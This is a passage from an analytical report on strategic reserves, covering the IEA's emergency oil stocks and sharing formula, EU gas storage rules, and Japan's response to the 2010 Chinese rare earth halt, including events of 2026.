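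Existing enrichment plants in several Western countries also helped, though most were ordinary commercial plants, not insurance against a cut-off. EU plants supplied 8.8 million SWU to EU utilities in 2025, a third more than the year before. Some of this might otherwise have gone to the United States. According to the EIA, American purchases of Dutch and French enrichment fell by 1.6 million SWU in the same year, while purchases from Russia rose. Deliveries vary from year to year, so these figures do not prove that supply was diverted. But American and European utilities depend on the same few companies, so capacity that one side secures is unavailable to the other.

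It is too early to judge the new American producers. They will be more expensive than the Russian plants they replace, and the US government will have to decide whether to keep protecting them after 2040. They will be most useful as insurance against Russia if they open close to the end of the waivers, but Urenco's timetable suggests this is hard even for an experienced company.

Expanding enrichment in countries that already do it at least does not spread the technology. Mintz and Sharp want to meet growing demand while limiting access to that technology. They worry that American policy is moving in the other direction, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to pursue at least 19 nuclear cooperation agreements by the end of 2028, in addition to the 26 in force. To meet that deadline, American negotiators may relax their opposition to enrichment in the countries that sign.

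## The IEA's emergency oil stocks

Emergency oil stocks, unlike the nuclear fuel reserves, come with an agreement on how to share supplies when many importers run short at once.

The industrial countries had no working arrangement of this kind in 1973, when members of OPEC, the exporters' organisation, imposed an embargo and cut production. The price of oil rose from about $3 to about $12 a barrel. According to Paterson and Fleming's *The International Energy Agency* (2021), importing governments struggled to act together and lacked basic information about the market. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposed a permanent group of importers, and in November 1974 sixteen governments signed the agreement that founded the IEA. It now has 32 members.

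### The 90-day rule

Each member must hold enough oil to replace its net imports for 90 days, at the previous year's average rate. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as published on Likumi.lv, still begins with the original 60-day requirement, which the IEA's Governing Board raised in 1976. A member can meet part of the requirement with spare oil production or with plants that can switch to another fuel. Canada, Mexico and Norway do not have to hold stocks because they are net exporters.

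Corvia, an invented country, uses 1 million barrels of oil a day, of which it produces 200,000 and imports 800,000. It must hold 90 days of imports, or 72 million barrels. Some oil in any tank is inaccessible even in an emergency, so the agreement requires members to subtract 10 percent from what they hold. Corvia therefore needs 80 million barrels in its tanks, which is 100 days of imports. If it lost half its imports and kept consuming at the same rate, the 72 million barrels would last 180 days.

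### The sharing formula

The agreement's founders intended members to share oil in an emergency rather than each rely on its own stocks. If the group loses at least 7 percent of its oil supply, every member must cut consumption by 7 percent, and the members then share the remaining oil. If the loss reaches 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent.

The formula first works out how far the group's supply falls short of this reduced consumption. It divides that gap among members in proportion to the stocks they are supposed to hold, and each member covers its part from its own tanks:

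supply right = reduced consumption − (own stock duty ÷ group's stock duty) × group's gap

A member with less oil than its supply right receives the difference from members with more, which must sell their excess at ordinary commercial prices.

Suppose Corvia belongs to a group that uses 10 million barrels of oil a day, and a war cuts the group's imports by 1 million. Corvia had bought heavily from the producer whose supply was lost, so its own imports fall by half.

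| Thousand barrels a day | Corvia | Other members | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Own production | 200 | 5,800 | 6,000 |
| Normal net imports | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Net imports after the loss | 400 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Consumption after a 7 percent cut | 930 | 8,370 | 9,300 |
| Part of the gap to cover from stocks | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Supply right | 870 | 8,130 | 9,000 |
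| Oil available before sharing | 600 | 8,400 | 9,000 |
| Received or given up | +270 | −270 | 0 |

Corvia has lost 400,000 barrels a day. It saves 70,000, takes 60,000 from its stock and receives 270,000 from the other members. At that rate its stock would last more than three years. Without the other members, it would have to draw 330,000 barrels a day and would run out in about seven months. A country that trusts the formula can therefore manage with a much smaller stock.

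A country that neglects its duties also loses out under the formula. The formula uses the stock Corvia should hold, so if the tanks were empty, Corvia would go without the 60,000 barrels. The formula also includes the 7 percent cut in consumption, whether or not Corvia makes it.

A separate rule protects a single member that loses supply. If Corvia alone lost 400,000 barrels a day, the group's loss would be 4 percent, too small for the general trigger. Corvia would absorb the first 7 percent of its consumption, or 70,000 barrels, and the other members would supply the remaining 330,000 in proportion to their oil use. This rule is the closest oil equivalent to the nuclear reserves, but it has no last-resort condition.

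The founders also tried to keep politics out of the decision to share oil. In 1973 a joint response through the OECD, the wider organisation of industrial countries, needed every member's consent. Under the 1974 agreement, the IEA's staff determine whether a large enough loss of supply has occurred. If it has, sharing follows unless governments vote by special majority to stop it. According to the IEA's own history, the whole process takes 24 days or less.

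### Why members release stocks instead

Members have apparently never used the formula. In the crisis of 1979 to 1981, supply losses stayed below 7 percent, but high prices still did serious economic damage. In a June 1980 letter, the IEA's executive director also narrowed the trigger by excluding strikes, ordinary market fluctuations and interruptions likely to end soon.

In 1984 the Governing Board therefore adopted a looser procedure that required no minimum loss of supply. In what is called a collective action, governments consult, agree on a total and put oil from their stocks on the market together. The first collective action, in 1991, was still largely improvised.

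Sharing would also have been hard to run. According to the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*, the IEA tested the system seven times between 1976 and 1992, and each test took governments and oil companies many weeks of work. A stock release, by contrast, leaves traders to decide where the oil goes. Until 1998, American law still protected oil companies from antitrust claims only when they helped with sharing, not with stock releases (Federal Register, 1998).

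The looser procedure brings back some of the politics the founders wanted to avoid, because nothing happens until governments agree. In practice they have agreed quickly. In 2026 they met ten days after the war in the Gulf began and announced a release the next day.

Paterson and Fleming wrote in 2021 that no disruption had yet reached 7 percent, but the one in 2026 probably did. World supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). Before the disruption, the world had been using a little over 100 million barrels a day. When the IEA lacks detailed figures from companies, its manual has it assume that members lose supply in the same proportion as the world. By that rough method, the disruption met the general trigger, but the March announcements describe only a stock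 release and additional national measures.

### Who holds the oil

The IEA owns no emergency oil. Its *Oil security and emergency response* describes three ways members can hold their stocks, and many countries use more than one.

- The government buys and owns the oil, usually with money from its budget. The United States, the Czech Republic and New Zealand do this.
- A special agency holds it, as in Germany, Belgium and Hungary. Some of these agencies belong to the state and others to the oil industry, but all need the government's permission to release compulsory stocks.
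- The government orders oil companies to keep a minimum amount in their tanks. Britain, Australia and Sweden rely on this method.

In an emergency, a government that owns oil can sell it, but one that relies on companies can only lower the minimum they must hold, and a company that expects prices to rise may prefer to keep the oil. Stocks held by companies are cheaper for the treasury but give the government less control over when the oil reaches the market. Critics of public stocks argue that they lead companies to store less.

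A member can also keep part of its stock in another country. The host government must first promise not to obstruct delivery in an emergency, much as Kazakhstan promised the IAEA. This may be the cheapest way for a small country without spare storage to reach 90 days, but part of its reserve then depends on the host keeping that promise when the host is short of oil too.

IEA members choose whether to hold crude oil or finished fuels. Crude gives a country with refineries more choice over which fuels to make, but it has to be refined before a lorry can use it. Similarly, the IAEA's uranium has to be made into reactor fuel before a power plant can use it.

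### Why non-members benefit too

Oil from emergency stocks goes to whoever pays the market price. A cargo that an American refinery no longer needs can go to India instead, so extra oil in one country holds down the price worldwide. If a release keeps the world price $15 a barrel lower, a country that buys 1 million barrels a day saves $15 million a day, whether or not it contributed oil.

Every government would therefore prefer that others pay for the stocks. The 90-day requirement addresses this among members, as does the principle that each contributes to a release in proportion to its oil consumption. But the IEA cannot require anything of non-members, and a large one could offset much of a release by buying the cheaper oil for its own stocks. The IEA asks major consumers outside the group not to stockpile during a release.

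In 2026 China, which is not an IEA member, cut its crude imports by nearly half compared with the pre-war level. In July the IEA credited it with helping to stabilise the market, a benefit that the agency's members did not pay for.

Free-riding was easier to find inside the group. Belgium initially pledged 0.3 million barrels in 2026, while Hungary, with a much smaller economy, pledged 6.1 million. Belgium's energy minister had argued that the stocks existed to guarantee supply, not to manage prices. Oil Review's *Бельгія вирішила вивільнити 35 тис. тонн дизельного пального зі стратегічних резервів* (2026) reports that the government changed its position on 3 November and agreed to release 35,000 tonnes of diesel, about 260,000 barrels. That is roughly the amount the IEA had listed for Belgium in March.

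### How much a release lowers the price

A release's effect on oil prices is hard to measure because nobody can observe what oil would have cost without it. One method is to follow the price in the hours around an announcement, but this misses whatever traders had already expected and picks up any other news that arrives at the same time. Another is to model supply, demand and storage and then remove the released barrels, but the result depends heavily on how strongly buyers are assumed to react to prices.

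A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. By 7 October 2026, members had released an average of about 1.5 million barrels a day for seven months, or 1.5 percent of world consumption. If the price must rise 10 percent to cut world consumption by 1 percent, the release kept the price about 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If a 5 percent rise is enough, the effect is half as large. The effect is smaller still if companies store some of the extra oil.

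The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said in March that the announcement had already helped restrain prices, according to 2 News' *Oil Prices*. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was above $100 a barrel at the time, but that alone doesn't show whether he was right, since the price might have been higher without the announcement. An IEA handbook cites an internal study that found clear benefits from emergency stocks at relatively low cost. The IEA runs the system it was assessing, so an independent estimate would carry more weight.

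### The five releases before 2026

1. In 1991, as the Gulf War began, members made oil available. The American part of the sale was about 17 million barrels, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026).
2. In 2005, hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged oil rigs, pipelines and refineries in the Gulf of Mexico. The United States sold about 11 million barrels.
3. In 2011, members responded to the long loss of Libyan oil during the country's civil war.
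4. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they committed 62.7 million barrels.
5. In April 2022 they added another 120 million.

The IEA also suspended the 90-day rule for the two emergency releases in 2022 and advised members not to refill their stocks yet. The suspension and the advice were still in force that October, when most of the oil had already reached the market, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *IEA's collective oil stock release remains active, no plans for extra release* (2022). Waiting makes sense because governments that rushed to refill would push the price back up, but it leaves them with less oil for the next emergency.

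### The release of March 2026

War in the Gulf began on 28 February 2026. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March exports through the strait were below a tenth of their normal level. The IEA (2026) announced that day that its members had unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the two releases of 2022 combined. At the time, member governments held over 1.2 billion barrels, and companies held another 600 million under government orders.

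Members' individual pledges totaled 426 million barrels. The United States promised 172 million, all of it crude, and Japan almost 80 million. Canada and Mexico, which are exempt from the 90-day rule, promised extra production instead of stocks. Nearly three-quarters of the total was crude, although European countries mostly offered finished fuels. Asian and Pacific members could start supplying oil at once, while oil from Europe and the Americas was due from the end of March.

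The lost traffic through Hormuz was at least 18 million barrels a day, so the release of 400 million barrels would have replaced it for about 22 days, and the strait stayed dangerous for much longer. The stocks were still useful because other supplies made up for most of the loss. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent oil by other routes, and the United States, Brazil, Venezuela and Kazakhstan exported more. World supply actually fell by 8 million barrels a day, which the release could have covered for 50 days.

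Members spread the release over a much longer period, so it covered about a fifth of the loss up to October. Lower consumption covered more. According to Libnanews' *Oil* (2026), world demand in the second quarter was 5 million barrels a day below the previous year's, a fall over three times the average rate of release. Part of this fall occurred because some people and companies could no longer afford the fuel. The stocks reduced how far consumption had to fall and gave exporters time to find other routes.

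| Date | Released since March 2026 (million barrels) |
|---|---|
| July | about 290 |
| 7 October | about 325 |
| 13 November | 349 |
| End of February 2027, as planned | about 420 |

Members released most of the oil early, at more than 2 million barrels a day until July and then about half a million a day until mid-November. This pace suited the early months, when alternative routes were least developed, but it left governments with few of the promised barrels when diesel became scarce in the autumn.

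### Diesel and the American threat

By October, diesel had become the main problem. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and blocked tankers, and diesel prices had reached records in many countries. More crude could do little to help where too few refineries were working.

Geo News (2026) reports that President Trump warned he might ban American diesel exports if other governments did not put more diesel on the market. Hürriyet Daily News describes the threat as directed at Europe, which imports part of its diesel. The IEA's members had agreed in 1974 to share oil in an emergency, and the United States, the largest member, was now threatening to withhold diesel from the others. The sharing formula would have obliged a member with more than its supply right to help the rest, but it was not in force, and a collective action puts no comparable limit on exports.

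On 2 October the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel to come in the first 20 days. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports that they also reaffirmed that they would not restrict energy exports to one another. The threat seems to have moved European governments to act, but it produced little new oil. EU governments and analysts at the bank JPMorgan both concluded that members had already promised most of the 100 million barrels in March.

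On 7 October the IEA's members supported finishing the March release as soon as possible and giving priority to diesel. Four days later Birol wrote to all of them, including those that had met their pledges, asking whether they could release more. Governments still held more than 200 million barrels of diesel.

The next plan was smaller. According to Al Bayan, members intended to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027. About 15 million of these would be diesel, or about 140,000 barrels a day, almost all from government stocks in France and Germany. The IEA called it a "critical bridge" until refineries recovered.

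The Belgian and French governments also disagreed about what the stocks were for. Belgium sold its diesel at the market price, as its law requires, while France sold to distributors at a discount, and the supermarket chain E.Leclerc cut the price by 21 cents a litre at 742 filling stations. The IEA says its system is not a tool for controlling prices. But relieving a shortage is hard to separate from controlling prices, because most buyers experience a shortage as a higher price. A discount still has a drawback, since cheaper diesel encourages drivers to use more of it.

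North Sea crude for prompt delivery fell from $136 a barrel in early October to about $93 in mid-November. The release can explain only a small part of the drop, because world production had risen by 5.3 million barrels a day since August as Gulf exports recovered. European diesel fell by 11 percent over the same weeks and still cost 77 percent more than before the war.

### The American reserve after the release

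The United States keeps its government oil stock in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a set of salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. Congress created the reserve in 1975. It held more than 700 million barrels at the end of 2009, close to its capacity of 714 million. OpenAI has compared compute to this reserve.

By 27 November 2026 the US emergency oil reserve was down to 270 million barrels, nearly the lowest level since weekly records began in 1982. Analysts quoted in Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* expected it to fall to about 240 million once the last promised barrels had left. The March release took 172 million, but earlier sales had already drained much of the reserve. Nearly 70 percent of the oil released between 1985 and 2025 left after 2013, according to GAO findings reported in UA.News' *IEA accelerated oil reserve release due to tight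 diesel market* (2026). Some of those sales were made only to raise money for the government.

Not all of the remaining oil is usable. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has warned that draining the reserve too far could damage the caverns, and withdrawals slow as the level falls. Analysts disagree about the practical minimum, and some think the reserve has already reached it.

Offshore Technology (2026) reports that in March the government expected to deliver its 172 million barrels in about 120 days and return around 200 million to the reserve within a year. In mid-November it still had about 37 million to deliver. Even if it returned the full 200 million, the reserve would be less than two-thirds full. Refilling also adds to demand, so the government must choose between buying soon, which keeps prices up, and waiting, which risks another disruption with little oil in reserve.

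### What governments changed afterwards

The European Commission drafted rules that would make member states match their emergency stocks to the fuels they use, especially diesel and jet fuel. EU refineries make about 85 percent of the diesel and 70 percent of the jet fuel the region needs, according to PortNews' *EU plans to tie emergency oil reserves to diesel and jet fuel* (2026). The draft left the minimum size of the stocks unchanged. The rules would have helped with the 2026 diesel shortage, but at a higher cost, since finished fuels are more expensive to store than crude.

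Asian countries were more exposed, because about 80 percent of the oil passing through Hormuz normally goes to Asia and most of them are outside the IEA. Non-members had benefited from the release through its effect on the world price, but had no claim on any member's oil. In November Japan set up a working group to help its neighbours build reserves, and offered them unused tanks, including some at closed refineries. It also signed a three-year agreement to help the Philippines build its own stock. Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia supported the idea of joint storage, according to UA.News' *Japan creates Asian oil shortage response group*, but no government had yet agreed to let another use its oil.

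## Europe's gas storage rules after 2022

Europe uses its stored gas every winter, unlike emergency oil stocks, which can sit untouched for years. Companies pump gas underground in summer, when demand is low, and withdraw it in winter, when it covers 25 to 30 percent of EU consumption. Someone therefore has to buy gas to refill storage every year, whatever the price. Before 2022, the EU left this to companies and national governments. After Russia cut its deliveries, the EU set a binding minimum storage level for each autumn.

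### What went wrong in 2021 and 2022

Russia provided 45 percent of the EU's gas imports in 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Security of the supply of gas in the EU* (2024). Its state-controlled exporter, Gazprom, also controlled about 10 percent of the EU's underground storage. That year Gazprom's sites were much emptier than in previous years and than other sites in the EU. Gazprom could thus both withhold new gas and leave part of the reserve unfilled. In January 2022, a month before the invasion of Ukraine, most national regulators still did not report storage levels as a big concern.

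Gazprom then cut its pipeline deliveries in stages. Russian pipeline gas fell from 41 percent of EU imports in 2021 to 10 percent in 2023. The wholesale price reached €339 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in August 2022, compared with €51 a year earlier, and electricity prices rose with it. The European Commission estimates that energy subsidies cost EU governments €390 billion in 2022.

### The 2022 storage regulation

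The EU responded in June 2022 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1032* (2022). Each country had to fill the gas storage on its territory to 80 percent of capacity by 1 November 2022 and to 90 percent by that date in later years, and meet intermediate targets along the way. A country more than five percentage points behind had to act at once, and the Commission could eventually order it to do so. The targets did not apply during an EU-wide or regional gas emergency declared by the Commission.

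Some countries have far more storage than they need, so the regulation capped the duty at 35 percent of a country's average yearly consumption. Suppose Corvia, the invented country from the oil example, uses 10 billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas a year and can store 5 bcm. Filling 90 percent of that capacity would take 4.5 bcm, but the cap lowers its duty to 3.5 bcm.

Countries without storage also benefit from their neighbours' reserves. The regulation required companies in these countries to arrange to store 15 percent of the country's yearly consumption elsewhere in the EU, unless their governments agreed on another way to share the burden. A neighbour of Corvia that used 4 bcm a year would have to store 0.6 bcm abroad. Ireland, Cyprus and Malta were exempt as long as they had no direct link to another member's gas network.

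Governments could choose who filled the storage. They could require gas suppliers to store a minimum amount, pay traders to store gas, make companies give up storage space they had booked but not used, or appoint a buyer to fill any space the market left empty.

To prevent a repeat of the Gazprom problem, every storage operator also needed a certificate from a national authority. The authority had to refuse certification if the operator's owner could endanger supply, and it could then force the owner to sell. Priority for certification went to large sites that had been less than 30 percent full, on average, at the end of March in 2021 and 2022.

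The regulation had no general trigger for releasing the gas. Traders could withdraw most of it whenever the price suited them, although the February target discouraged them from emptying the stores in midwinter. Only withdrawals of gas that a government had set aside as "strategic storage" required official permission. The EU had therefore guaranteed a stock at the start of winter but had much less control over how much remained at the end.

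The EU met its targets easily at first, and its stores were 99 percent full in November 2023. But they had averaged 91.5 percent full on 1 November from 2016 to 2020, when there was no EU storage rule. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the rule created certainty without changing normal practice very much.

### Sharing and buying gas together

EU law already required neighbouring countries to help one another in a severe gas shortage. A country that can no longer supply its households and essential social services can ask its neighbours for gas, which they must provide in return for compensation. The countries were supposed to agree on the technical, legal and financial details by December 2018. The Commission thought 40 such agreements were necessary, but none existed by the deadline and only eight existed by January 2024.

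Fair compensation was one of the main obstacles. A country that sends gas abroad may have to shut down its own factories, and governments found it hard to agree on how much to pay for that. From 2023 the EU applied default terms to countries without an agreement. No government is known to have invoked the duty, so it appears that no gas has been sent under it. The auditors also found that six countries' emergency plans included cutting off gas to a neighbour as a possible response.

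The EU's joint purchasing scheme, AggregateEU, began in April 2023, after the worst of the crisis. Companies enter how much gas they want and in which country. The platform adds up these requests, invites suppliers to make offers and matches the two sides. Each buyer then negotiates its own contract, and the price offered on the platform binds neither side. This limits the bargaining power buyers might have gained by acting together.

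The European Commission reports that in five rounds of joint purchasing, companies requested more than 55 bcm of gas, suppliers offered more than 63 bcm and the platform matched more than 43 bcm. PRISMA (2025), which ran the platform, reports requests for more than 119 bcm over seven rounds. None of these figures measures deliveries. The Commission has no right to see the contracts, so it can't tell how much gas companies bought or whether they paid less than they would have elsewhere. Serbia Energy says companies contracted only about 1 bcm, but gives no source. The EU has nevertheless made voluntary joint purchasing permanent, according to Frontier Economics' *Frontier supports European Commission review of common gas purchasing*.

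### What carried Europe through the winter of 2022–23

In July 2022 the Commission estimated that a complete Russian cut-off could leave the EU 30 billion cubic metres (bcm) short of gas by the end of winter, even with high imports of liquefied natural gas. Governments set a voluntary target of cutting consumption by 15 percent, or 45 bcm, between August and March. Consumption fell by 18 percent, or about 54 bcm on the same basis. The Commission attributes one-sixth of the winter's reduction to warm weather.

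| Contribution | Approximate size | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lower consumption, apart from the weather | 45 bcm | August 2022 to March 2023 |
| Mild weather | 9 bcm | August 2022 to March 2023 |
| Additional LNG imports | 40 bcm | 2022 compared with 2021 |
| Storage | 25–30 percent of consumption | A typical winter |

These amounts cannot simply be added together, because they cover different periods and some of the extra LNG went into storage. Consumption fell by more than the shortfall the Commission had feared, even without counting savings due to the weather. Storage was essential on cold days, but it mostly moved gas from summer to winter, as it does every year, while the new supply came largely by ship.

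Much of the saving was involuntary. Industry accounted for 43 percent of the total saving, and some factories stopped production because they could not afford the gas. In late 2023, output of steel, basic chemicals and paper was still below its earlier level. Governments also ran campaigns to save energy and limited heating in some buildings, but the auditors could not separate the effect of these measures from that of high prices.

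### How a deadline raises the price

A trader normally stores gas if the winter price exceeds the summer price by more than the cost of storage. If gas for winter delivery sells at €40 per MWh and storage costs €3, the trader will pay up to €37 in summer and leave the store empty if the price is higher.

A legal target removes this limit. Sellers know how much gas Europe must buy and by when, because the target and current storage levels are public. If the market is tight, they can hold out for €45, and whoever has to fill the store loses €8 on every MWh. German companies had to store about 125 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the summer of 2025 to meet their targets, according to SHK-Journal's *Niedrige Füllstände* (2026). A loss of €8 per MWh on that amount would total €1 billion.

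The high summer price also deters traders who would otherwise have stored gas at their own expense. Governments and companies that have no choice must then do more of the filling, which gives sellers still more reason to wait. The effect is weaker when many sellers compete. A government that ordered companies to hold spare computing capacity by a fixed date could face the same problem with chip suppliers.

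In 2022, Trading Hub Europe, the company that manages the German gas market, bought about 50 TWh of gas for storage on the government's instructions and with state-backed credit. It spent almost €9 billion, or roughly €175 per MWh. At the average 2023 price of about €45 per MWh, the same gas would have been worth a little over €2 billion. The actual loss depended on when the company sold each part of the gas.

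German gas customers covered the loss through a levy that began in October 2022. By 2025 it was about €3 per MWh, or €60 a year for a household using 20 MWh. Until the end of 2024, Germany also charged the levy on gas that left the country, so customers in Austria and the Czech Republic helped pay for German storage. The federal government abolished the levy in January 2026 and paid off the remaining balance.

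The purchases may have been justified, since nobody knew in August 2022 that the winter would be mild, and running out of gas would have cost Germany far more. But buying a reserve during an emergency is expensive and makes the emergency worse for everyone else.

### The looser rules of 2025

By early 2025 the 90 percent storage target had become a problem. A cold winter had left stores emptier than in the previous two years, and traders expected heavy buying before November. The European Parliament's *Gas storage* attributed the higher cost of summer refilling to speculation around the target. Politicians have a reason to blame speculators, but a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the German economy ministry reached a similar conclusion, finding that the targets had worked as an emergency measure in 2022 but were now distorting the market.

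The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1733* (2025) extended the scheme to the end of 2027 and loosened it in several ways:

- A country may reach 90 percent on any day between 1 October and 1 December, and does not have to stay there.
- The intermediate targets are only indicative.
- In difficult conditions, such as high prices or too small a gap between summer and winter prices, a country may fall 10 percentage points short.
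- Countries that produce more gas than they use, or have a very large store that fills slowly, may fall another 5 points short.
- The Commission may allow a further 5 points for one season if conditions stay bad.

The Commission can also no longer order a country to catch up, only recommend it. A country that qualified for every exception could stop filling its storage at 70 percent, before counting the cap for countries with a lot of storage. The change is meant to keep sellers from knowing when Europe will buy and how much, but it also leaves importers unsure how much gas will be in store.

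### The shortage of 2026

The new rules were soon severely tested when EU stores ended the 2025–26 winter only about 28 percent full, compared with 34 percent a year earlier. Goldmann explains in *Gasvorräte schwinden* that companies in Germany had stored little gas the previous summer because summer gas cost more than gas for winter delivery. The country's largest store, at Rehden, was just 11 percent full in January 2026. Gazprom had controlled Rehden until 2022, and a company owned by the German state now runs it. The change of ownership ended the risk of Russian manipulation but did not make storing gas profitable.

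Then the war in the Gulf disrupted LNG shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. On 20 March the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, urged governments to lower their targets to 80 percent as early as possible, according to Reuters' *EU urges members to cut gas-storage targets due to Iran war* (2026). In his letter, quoted by Euronews (2026), he recalled "the pitfalls of uncoordinated action". He wanted companies to start refilling early and spread their purchases over a longer period. Denmark was among the countries that used the exceptions.

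Many buyers still delayed purchases in the hope of lower prices, according to an IEA analysis that Fakti.bg's *IAEA warning* attributes to the wrong agency. WAM's *EU gas storage at 70% as prices top €73/MWh* (2026) reports that the price instead rose above €73 per MWh by late September, more than double its February level. The stores were then 70 percent full, 12 percentage points lower than a year earlier. They had started the refilling season 6 points lower than the year before, so about half the gap dated from the previous winter.

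EU storage peaked at just under 75 percent in late October and had fallen to 64.5 percent by the end of November, the lowest for that date since records began in 2011. These figures come from TASS's *Europe enters winter with record-low gas storage levels* (2026), which used data from the European storage industry. The EU missed even the reduced 80 percent target by about 5.5 bcm. Reaching 90 percent would have required storing roughly 17 bcm more. At the September price, that gas would have cost about €13 billion, and buying it would have raised the price further.

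Germany's gas storage was only 61 percent full on 1 November, against a national target of about 70 percent. Economy minister Katherina Reiche refused to intervene, and the head of the energy regulator, Klaus Müller, said meeting the targets was no longer essential because Germany could now import LNG directly. ZDFheute's *Gasspeicher-Betreiber warnen vor Engpass bei extremer Kälte* reports a warning from the storage operators' association, Ines, that a winter as cold as 2010 could leave the country up to 6.6 TWh short in each of the first three months of 2027. Each monthly shortfall would equal about a day and a half of winter consumption, but on the worst days the gap could reach 40 percent of normal January use. Ines expects no shortage in a normal winter. Its members have an interest in the warning because they earn money from storage, but their calculation already assumes that LNG terminals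 run at full capacity.

LNG protects Germany from Russia better than storage alone did. It also exposes the country to Asian buyers, who can outbid it for cargoes, and to the United States, which provides most of its LNG imports. A reserve held back from the market would help with both risks. According to an unconfirmed account in *Gasspeicher Deutschland* (2026), the German cabinet approved a 24 TWh reserve of this kind in November. That is slightly more than the total shortage in the Ines scenario, so the reserve could cover it if the gas could be withdrawn fast enough on the coldest days. Filling is due to begin in 2027, funded by another levy.

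The timing of Germany's first strategic gas reserve could be poor. Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Gasspeicher leeren sich so schnell wie seit zehn Jahren nicht* reports that, according to the IEA, EU stores could end the winter at a record low if the LNG disruption continues. Germany would then be buying gas for its reserve in the same summer that the rest of Europe was refilling unusually empty stores. The EU's ban on Russian LNG will also extend to long-term contracts from January 2027, removing another source of supply.

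## Mineral stockpiles after China's 2010 restriction on Japan

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electric motors, phones and missile guidance systems. In 2010 China produced 97 percent of the world's basic rare earth oxides, according to *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (Beattie, 2015). By comparison, Russia supplied less than half of the EU's gas imports before it cut deliveries. China's rare earth shipments to Japan, the largest importer, suddenly stopped in 2010.

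### The halt in autumn 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat rammed two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later Japanese companies began reporting that rare earths were not leaving Chinese ports, according to Wang, Cook and Teixeira in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*.

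Japan released the captain within days of the first reports. Chinese customs offices soon cleared some shipments, but delays continued well into November. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) puts the stoppage at nearly two months. A timeline from StratCom COE dates full recovery to 29 November, ten weeks after the first reports, and lists a ten-day suspension of shipments to the EU and the United States in October.

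China never announced a ban, and a trade official denied one on 23 September (Reuters, *China denies rare earth ban on Japan*, 2010). Premier Wen Jiabao repeated the denial in October. Sceptics attribute the shortage to China's decision in July to cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent, partly to favour its own manufacturers. Erickson (2019) cites estimates that exporters used only 53 percent of their quota in 2009, but that the 2010 cuts raised the figure to 93 percent. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, argued that the disruptions in Japan's imports did not fit an export ban.

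The evidence for a deliberate halt is stronger. Japan's economy ministry surveyed 152 companies that October. Of the 66 that replied, all 31 that traded in rare earths reported trouble importing them (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). Observers at the time did not expect exporters to run out of quota before late October, yet even those with plenty left were holding back shipments. One manufacturing executive in China said customs officials had told him to stop exports until the 29th. In 2012 the *People's Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, more or less admitted that China had halted shipments.

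Wang and colleagues also explain why the trade data might not show a ban. Monthly totals combine cheap, plentiful metals such as cerium with scarce heavy ones such as dysprosium, and a rise in price can hide a fall in tonnage. Vekasi notes that Japanese companies and officials had a reason to exaggerate, but this motive would not explain the Chinese accounts.

If a supply guarantee had covered Japan but required proof of a political embargo, Japan would have had to prove that China had given an order it denied giving, and shipments would probably have resumed before anyone ruled on the claim.

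Prices peaked in the summer of 2011, more than six months after shipments to Japan had recovered, so the halt alone cannot explain the spike. The quotas were still in force and probably contributed. The United States challenged them at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012, and in 2014 the WTO rejected China's argument that the quotas protected the environment. China kept them near their 2010 level through 2014. A buyer that depended on the WTO would have waited years for relief from a published restriction, and the case did not address undeclared restrictions.

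### How Japan cut its dependence

On 1 October 2010, with shipments still disrupted, Japan's economy ministry invited companies to propose ways to use less Chinese rare earth. It offered about ¥42 billion ($513 million) in subsidies and aimed to reduce reliance on China by a third. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 sought to use less of the metals or find substitutes, 62 were for recycling, and only seven were for new sources of supply. The other 26 covered experiments and assessments of facilities.

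Manufacturers replaced rare earths fastest where the metal had a simple function. By 2012 some makers of high-end glass had replaced the cerium oxide in their polishing powders with other materials, including zirconium, according to Seaman (2012). Dysprosium and terbium are harder to replace in high-temperature magnets because they keep the magnets magnetic in the heat.

New supply came mainly through JOGMEC, the state agency that also manages Japan's stockpile of rare metals. In 2011, JOGMEC and the trading company Sojitz set up Japan Australia Rare Earths (JARE) to finance the Australian miner Lynas. JARE provided $250 million in loans and equity, according to Caixin Global (2026). In return, under the original plan, Sojitz could buy about 8,500 tonnes of Lynas's output a year for ten years. Eco-Business' *Lynas seals Japan rare earth sales deal* puts this at nearly 30 percent of Japanese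 demand.

A stockpile would have helped Japan through one interruption, while the investment in Lynas was meant to provide metal every year. That depended on Lynas surviving competition from cheaper Chinese producers. In 2019, when Lynas was the only major rare earth producer outside China, its Japanese lenders gave it until 2030 to repay $147 million on easier terms, and Lynas promised Japanese customers more security of supply, Reuters reported. In 2023 JARE decided to invest another A$200 million, with an agreement for up to 65 percent of the company's dysprosium and terbium (Sojitz's *Securing Supply of Heavy Rare Earths to Japan*).

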